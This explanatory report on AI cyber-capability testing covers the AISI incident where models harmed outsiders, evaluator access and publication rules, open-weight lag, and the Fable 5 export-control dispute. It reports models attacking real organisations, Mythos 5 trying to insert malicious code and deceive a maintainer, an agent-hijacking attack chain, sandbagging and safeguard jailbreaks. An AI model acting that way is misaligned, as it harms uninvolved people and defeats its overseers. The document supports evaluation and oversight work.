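AISI used to give models open internet access in its cyber tests, because real attackers have it and models may need to download tools. In late July, some models used that access against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted an existing cyber range and a new one, and it records 19 such actions across ten of those runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering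 it and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI gives several reasons for this behavior. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the model to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system for monitoring the runs as they happened. Faulty instructions do not fully explain the behavior, because a model sometimes acted this way even when it had the information it needed.

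Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that these are counts, not rates. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so the totals don't show that Mythos 5 is more than eight times as dangerous.

It is fairer to compare the share of runs in which each model went out of bounds, which was 9 of 43 (21%) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time, which would normally count as significant. But the test assumes that the runs were independent and the conditions equal. Only some runs had faulty instructions, and some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The difference between the models may be real, but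 the evaluation was not designed to measure it.

Järviniemi and colleagues later found the same problem in models other than Mythos 5. In their simulations, six of seven models frequently went ahead with an attack even though, when asked separately, they answered that it would harm real people.

Other testers had similar failures. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Irregular traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one faulty test scenario. The commentary argues that testers should record the exact configuration of every run, so that if they find a fault months later, they can tell which results it affected. AISI had to search about 40,000 old transcripts after its incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted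 real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's later Zero Energy range also had a set-up error.

### What stricter isolation changes

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and was able to resume most testing around 1 October. By then, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that US agencies published similar voluntary advice on 16 October. The agencies recommend that testers let models reach only approved network addresses and that senior leaders approve the risks before testing resumes.

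These precautions take time and money. AISI's pause lasted about two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Monitoring every run as it happens requires staff and computing power, on top of the larger token budgets that good tests now need.

Isolating and monitoring tests also makes them less realistic. A real attacker can look up a manual or download a tool, and a model that can't may fail at a task it could do in practice, which lowers its score. Isolation also lowers scores by stopping models from looking up solutions, but this is justified because those solutions would inflate the results. A monitor that halts suspicious runs may stop legitimate attempts as well as dangerous ones.

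Scores from before and after internet access was removed are not directly comparable. If a new model does worse on a range in November than Mythos Preview did in May, the missing internet access could be the cause. AISI could check this by rerunning an older model under the new rules. It could also restore some realism by putting common tools and manuals inside the test network.

### What a published comparison must state

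Governments have begun to agree on standards for testing. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance document from a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union. For a comparison of two models' hacking ability, readers need at least the following:

- The exact version of each model, since AISI got different results from two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and who ran the tests.
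- Which safeguards were on, and how many attempts ended in a refusal.
- The limits on tokens, time and money, and whether scores were still rising when the models reached them.
- The scaffold, the tools, and how many answers each model could submit.
- The number of tasks and attempts, with a margin of error.
- How the testers looked for cheating, how much they found and how they scored it.
- Whether either model suspected a test, and what difference that made to the results.
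- How much internet access the models had, and how many runs a monitor stopped.
- Any known faults in the set-up, and which runs they affected.

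## Who gives evaluators access and who decides what they publish

Outside testers need the developer's help to supply much of this information. Only the developer can switch off its classifiers or know for certain which checkpoint it has handed over. Testers also need the developer's permission to run an unreleased model, and often its approval to publish their findings.

### What developers hand over

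Governments test closed models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The UK's AISI also works with OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily, and has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

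A tester needs at least a checkpoint of the model. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

Testers also need a version with fewer safeguards. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to CAISI, developers frequently provide one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that cybersecurity testers tried its models with and without safeguards. Some other assessors could read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This can expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

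Developers sometimes provide much more access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI tested its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototype safeguards and a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the AI monitors meant to catch misuse, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week from May to August 2025, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Real attackers would have none of this help, so the speed at which AISI broke the safeguards is weak evidence of how quickly a criminal could.

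CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows what testers can do with early access and enough time. CAISI studied the system's design before release and continued testing afterwards. It found two new vulnerabilities, which it at first thought OpenAI's other protections made useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

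Testers often have less time than that. In 2024, the British and American institutes had only "a limited period" of access to OpenAI's o1 model before its release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

The developer also helps decide the test conditions. After the July 2026 incidents at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It has good reason to be careful, since AISI had disabled the cyber classifiers on the OpenAI model that left the test network. But if a developer grants fewer such requests, its models will also tend to score lower.

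### Who approves the report

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with private testers. The contracts require testers to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. They define confidential information to include the output of unreleased models, anything the tester produced by using them, and the terms of the contract. A tester who finishes before the model's release therefore can't publish any scores without permission.

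OpenAI says it reviews outside assessors' drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all of these assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor who hopes for access to the next model still has a reason to avoid a dispute over the current one.

METR (2025) describes one such review. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could retrain it to reach the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat OpenAI's experiments, so METR and others reviewed its methods and results. Before publication, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper, because the company considers drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. The deleted reference was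 small, but it was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI had responded to a request for clearer risk thresholds, which readers would want to know about.

Testers can reduce this problem by stating whether the missing material matters. In early 2026 METR spent a month assessing the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, rather than the companies, on whether the redactions matter.

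### What the two governments publish

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet available to the public, but it had published only a handful of reports. Those on American models included two written jointly with the British institute, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on o1 a month later. Others covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

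Developers publish some of CAISI's other findings, as OpenAI did when it reported CAISI's view of GPT-5.5 in its system card. But developers decide what to include in their system cards.

AISI has been much more open about American models. It published its results for Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's announcement and for GPT-5.5 within a week of release. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had, a finding that a developer would be unlikely to publicise.

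As of the end of October 2026, AISI's blog had no post devoted to a model from Google, Meta or xAI, despite AISI's partnership with Google DeepMind. An outsider can't tell whether AISI didn't test these companies' models, found nothing of interest or kept the results private.

CAISI also has less control over its own publications. In June 2026 White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. They also had it remove its announcement of the May agreements. In April the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. CAISI was publishing again by 8 July, when it released a report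 on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Its joint report on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, followed on 23 July.

The executive order asked developers to share their most advanced models with the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The administration had finalised a framework for this by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

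The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

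Keeping some results secret is reasonable, because a detailed account of which systems a model can break into would help attackers. But that risk doesn't justify hiding the standards the government applies or the names of the companies that took part. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or skipped testing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

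In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let private evaluators work inside their companies. The change followed a break-in in July by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, spending six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

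Under an arrangement Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

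Reuters reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had initially sought significant power over what reviewers could publish because both companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators still have weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish.

OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors" on 16 November. They can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The scope and terms differ by assessor.

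| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
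| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Subject to redactions and delays |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some lessons published |

Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a safety monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this without OpenAI's confirmation only if it had other evidence, such as system logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also lets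 the company keep a true account out of the report if there is no other evidence.

Critics say these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

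OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. That is better than a flat ban, but an employee with something awkward to report may not want the company to know about the conversation.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. But he points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also reports objections to the terms from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious with assessors.

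Anthropic's terms for METR are clearly better for readers than OpenAI's terms for its assessors. Both companies still choose who evaluates them, and either could decline to renew an arrangement that embarrassed it.

The four OpenAI assessments mostly examine whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. None is designed to measure how well a model hacks, so anyone checking, for example, the claim that GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview still needs capability tests from bodies such as AISI, CAISI and Irregular.

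### What the law requires

The law requires very little outside testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, but developers may do this themselves. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply, and those that do also commit to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable.

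California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027.

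OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California and EU rules. In the United States, OpenAI's embedded assessments also help it meet a voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also committed to independent evaluations. None of these rules gives outside testers a general right to examine a closed model and publish the result.

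### Models that anyone can test

Most of these problems don't arise with open-weight models, because a tester can run one, remove its safeguards and publish the results without asking the developer. This may partly explain why so many of CAISI's public reports concern Chinese models.

CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, after assessing DeepSeek V3.1. According to NIST, it found the Moonshot model only modestly better than the DeepSeek model, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics, and still behind the leading American models. In July 2026 CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In overall ability it was closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so Chinese developers seem to be further behind in general than in cybersecurity.

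The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model's release and before Moonshot AI had published the weights. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best models did so on 20 on average. However, GPT-5.5 also scored zero at that stage in Lee and Brumley's original test, possibly because of its filters.

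UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a scale that combines results from many tests. A 400-point difference on this scale means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. Kimi K3's position is less certain than other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal could therefore use Kimi K3 much as it is, but would have to get past an American model's safeguards.

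### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched each with an earlier closed model that had performed about as well, and counted the months between each pair's release dates.

AISI used 70 of its short tasks, with five attempts at each and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, so it lagged them by four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches when it ran its full suite of 96 tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens.

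Both models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out a little less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking. DeepSeek's lag on this range must therefore be more than seven months, which is above the upper end of AISI's estimate.

The same method puts Kimi K3 roughly five months behind. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones in July, and Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, which suggests that such models have been catching up.

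There are two reasons not to rely on this trend. First, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched models from before the jump in April, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. If open-weight models take a long time to do so, the lag will grow. Second, AISI counts from release dates, but developers use their models internally before release, so the best existing models are further ahead than the estimate suggests. Anthropic's staff, for example, had an early version of Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the announcement.

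DeepSeek V4-Pro is less reliable than Opus 4.5 but much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.5. That would make up for some of the difference in reliability. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this simply by asking again.

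### Whether CAISI can fairly judge Chinese models

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in the success of American companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicised the Kimi K3 report as evidence that the United States still leads in AI. The White House had just shown that it could stop CAISI from publishing. Readers can reasonably ask whether CAISI would have released a report that put a Chinese model ahead.

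The results hold up fairly well against this suspicion. AISI carried out the Kimi K3 assessment with CAISI, and separately found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's own short tasks, which agrees with CAISI's earlier finding. AISI is part of the British government, which is a close American ally but has less to gain from an American company's lead. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is public, so anyone, including Moonshot AI, can run it on Kimi K3 and dispute the score. The report also includes findings that Moonshot AI could advertise, such as Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 and its completion of The Last Ones.

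The American results are harder to check because outsiders can't rerun the closed models with their safeguards off, and The Last Ones is not public. The report's text names both Chinese models but gives the results of the best American models as group averages, without naming them.

Joint testing also can't correct for bias in which reports CAISI publishes. Even accurate reports on Chinese models will give readers a lopsided picture if the US government publishes the weaknesses of foreign models and keeps most of its findings on American ones private. AISI's reports on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra partly fill this gap, but AISI can test such models before release only because their developers agree.

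## How a disputed safeguard finding led to export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, acting on an unpublished test in which researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards. The government did not publish its own assessment of the finding either. Most of what outsiders know about the finding comes from Anthropic or from an expert whom Anthropic asked to read Amazon's report.

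### What Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block

Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, went only to participants in Project Glasswing. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the project by early June. According to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is 40% of the price of Mythos Preview.

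After the dispute, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop. Much as Anthropic had planned in April, the classifiers should block prohibited and high-risk uses and allow benign work, such as repairing a known flaw. They also block many low-risk uses, which fall between these two groups, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

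Under this scheme, Anthropic treats searching code for vulnerabilities as high-risk if other widely available models could not find the same flaws, and as low-risk otherwise. The seriousness of a bypass therefore depends on what rival models can do, which is why GPT-5.5 became central to the argument.

Anthropic had tested the safeguards heavily before launch. An outside bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours, and the US government and AISI also attacked the safeguards. Anthropic says no tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different harmful requests. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the model's system card as reporting that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic therefore knew before launch that a skilled team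 could get past the safeguards in some way, and it had said publicly that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

### The directive of 12 June

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed the finding with White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Amazon would say only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

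The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to notify a single company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign customers in America and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone.

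The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not specify the military use at issue. Customers also receive only Fable 5's answers, not the model itself. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, but its existing rules generally do not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as an export. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

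### What each side said

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks found the refusal hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reputation for safety and its warnings about Mythos.

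An unnamed senior official was harsher, accusing the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking ability. This is the most serious version of the charge, and nobody has published evidence for it.

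Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes nearly all of this. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the vulnerabilities in the report were minor and already known, and that it had found other public models, including GPT-5.5, could discover them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

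Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether the company refused to act, but they may be describing the same conversation, in which officials wanted immediate action and the company wanted to see the evidence first. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's statement shows that it did not think the finding justified withdrawing the model. Without a record of the calls, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic also refused to make a fix.

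The government may have had other reasons. Tom's Hardware reports that a Semafor source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this when discussing the bypass. The two sides were already in conflict. In March, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection between that conflict and the export controls.

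Amazon's motives are unclear too. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, supplies much of the company's computing power and took part in Glasswing, so it stood to lose from a ban. But it also develops competing AI models. Given its financial stake in Anthropic, Amazon is unlikely to have invented a problem, but that stake isn't evidence that the problem was serious.

### What the finding demonstrated

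Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from reporting, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only known vulnerabilities and flaws they had planted themselves. They reported no new flaw in real software. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the model was doing ordinary defensive work, and that no developer could block such work without making its model worse at repairing software.

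Moussouris had relevant experience because she had helped renegotiate an international export agreement whose wording had accidentally covered defensive security work. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the document, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Her analysis would not cover any evidence the government may also have had from other companies.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. When it announced Fable 5's return, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

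This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the bypass could have produced on harder tasks. Like a saturated benchmark, a task that Haiku 4.5 can complete is too easy to separate a strong model from a weak one. Even if the bypass had given users the full ability of Mythos 5, Fable 5 would have done no better than GPT-5.5 on Amazon's simple flaws.

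A harder test, using only flaws that Mythos 5 can find and GPT-5.5 can't, could settle the question. Testers would apply the bypass to Fable 5 and count how many of those flaws it reports. Finding most of them would justify the administration's fear, while finding almost none would show that Anthropic is right that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic says its review supports the second conclusion, but neither the company nor the government has published such a test.

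### The security experts' letter

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, which more than 100 security professionals signed. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the letter describes the Mythos models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and a Chinese model offered similar help with reviewing code. SecurityWeek reports that they also warned that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous because Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones.

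The letter is persuasive about code review, which many models do well. It goes too far on exploits, because Mythos Preview had clearly beaten GPT-5.5 at writing them in both ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Most signatories had not read Amazon's report, and some worked for companies with an interest in the outcome. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, lists Nvidia and Google, both launch partners in Glasswing, among the signatories' employers.

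Anthropic's critics also had a reasonable argument. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get around those safeguards, Fable 5 might be dangerous for the reasons Anthropic had given. This argument depends on whether the bypass reached the dangerous abilities, which the public evidence does not settle.

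### The comparison with GPT-5.5-Cyber

On 22 June, with Anthropic's models still offline, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI described it as more capable than GPT-5.5, not just more permissive like the May preview, and reported that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* gave Mythos 5's score as 83.8% and asked why the government had acted against only one of the two companies. Neither the White House nor OpenAI answered Axios' questions.

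The scores do not show that OpenAI's model was better at hacking. CyberGym is close to saturated at this level. If both models attempted all 1,507 tasks, the 1.8-point gap is about 27 tasks. If the two results are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. The two companies may also have used different scaffolds and budgets.

OpenAI's result on ExploitGym is more interesting because that benchmark is far from saturated. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5, a difference of about 120 exploits if OpenAI used all 898 tasks. That suggests a substantial improvement, although some of it may come from the new model refusing less often.

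The 39.5% is not comparable with the 17.5% that Mythos Preview scored in Wang and colleagues' study, because OpenAI evidently tested under more favourable conditions or counted successes more generously. Wang and colleagues measured 13.4% for GPT-5.5, about half of OpenAI's figure for the same model, or 23.4% if any route to the flag counted. OpenAI also reported 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber on SEC-bench Pro, which tests the discovery of flaws, against 63.1% for GPT-5.5. It gave no score for an Anthropic model on either benchmark.

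The access terms matter as much as the scores in judging whether the government treated the companies equally.

| Model | Who could use it before any government action | Cyber safeguards | Known US action in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Any customer | Classifiers divert flagged requests to a weaker model | Export controls from 12 to 30 June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing participants | Lifted for defensive work | Export controls, with exemptions from 26 June |
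| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | Refusals and automatic blocking | None |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders | Fewest refusals, with stronger verification and monitoring | None |

GPT-5.5-Cyber was a restricted product, so its release was consistent with a policy of keeping powerful hacking tools from the public. Fable 5's closest counterpart was the ordinary GPT-5.5. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April and could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed it, yet the government left that model on sale. One possible justification is that Fable 5's underlying model was stronger, so a successful jailbreak would matter more.

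That justification does not explain the controls on Mythos 5. Its users were vetted defenders who already had access without the cyber safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing. The government might have had a separate reason to worry about foreign access to Mythos 5, such as the suspected Chinese breach. But OpenAI was expanding its trusted-access programme abroad at the time, with partners in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the EU. On the public evidence, the government treated two similar restricted products very differently and did not explain why.

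On 26 June, OpenAI said it would first offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Wingrove and Metz report that the administration had requested this. The government had therefore begun to restrain both companies, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request, and only after release.

### What CAISI and AISI contributed

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. The State, Defense and Energy departments did not formally review the order, and Kessler said the law did not require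 them to.

His answer implies that CAISI assessed the danger, but it doesn't show what CAISI tested before 12 June or what it concluded. CAISI has not published an assessment of Amazon's finding, and the White House told it in June to stop publishing evaluations.

Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's own summary, from an announcement it had good reason to make reassuring. If it is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's assessment could have supported an emergency order against the original version. CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June, or officials may have decided that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model, and a published assessment would show which explanation is right.

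AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but there is no sign that it took part in the American decision. AISI's jailbreak was arguably a more useful warning than Amazon's finding, because it extended to multi-step tasks. Nobody seems to have publicly compared the two.

### How the controls ended

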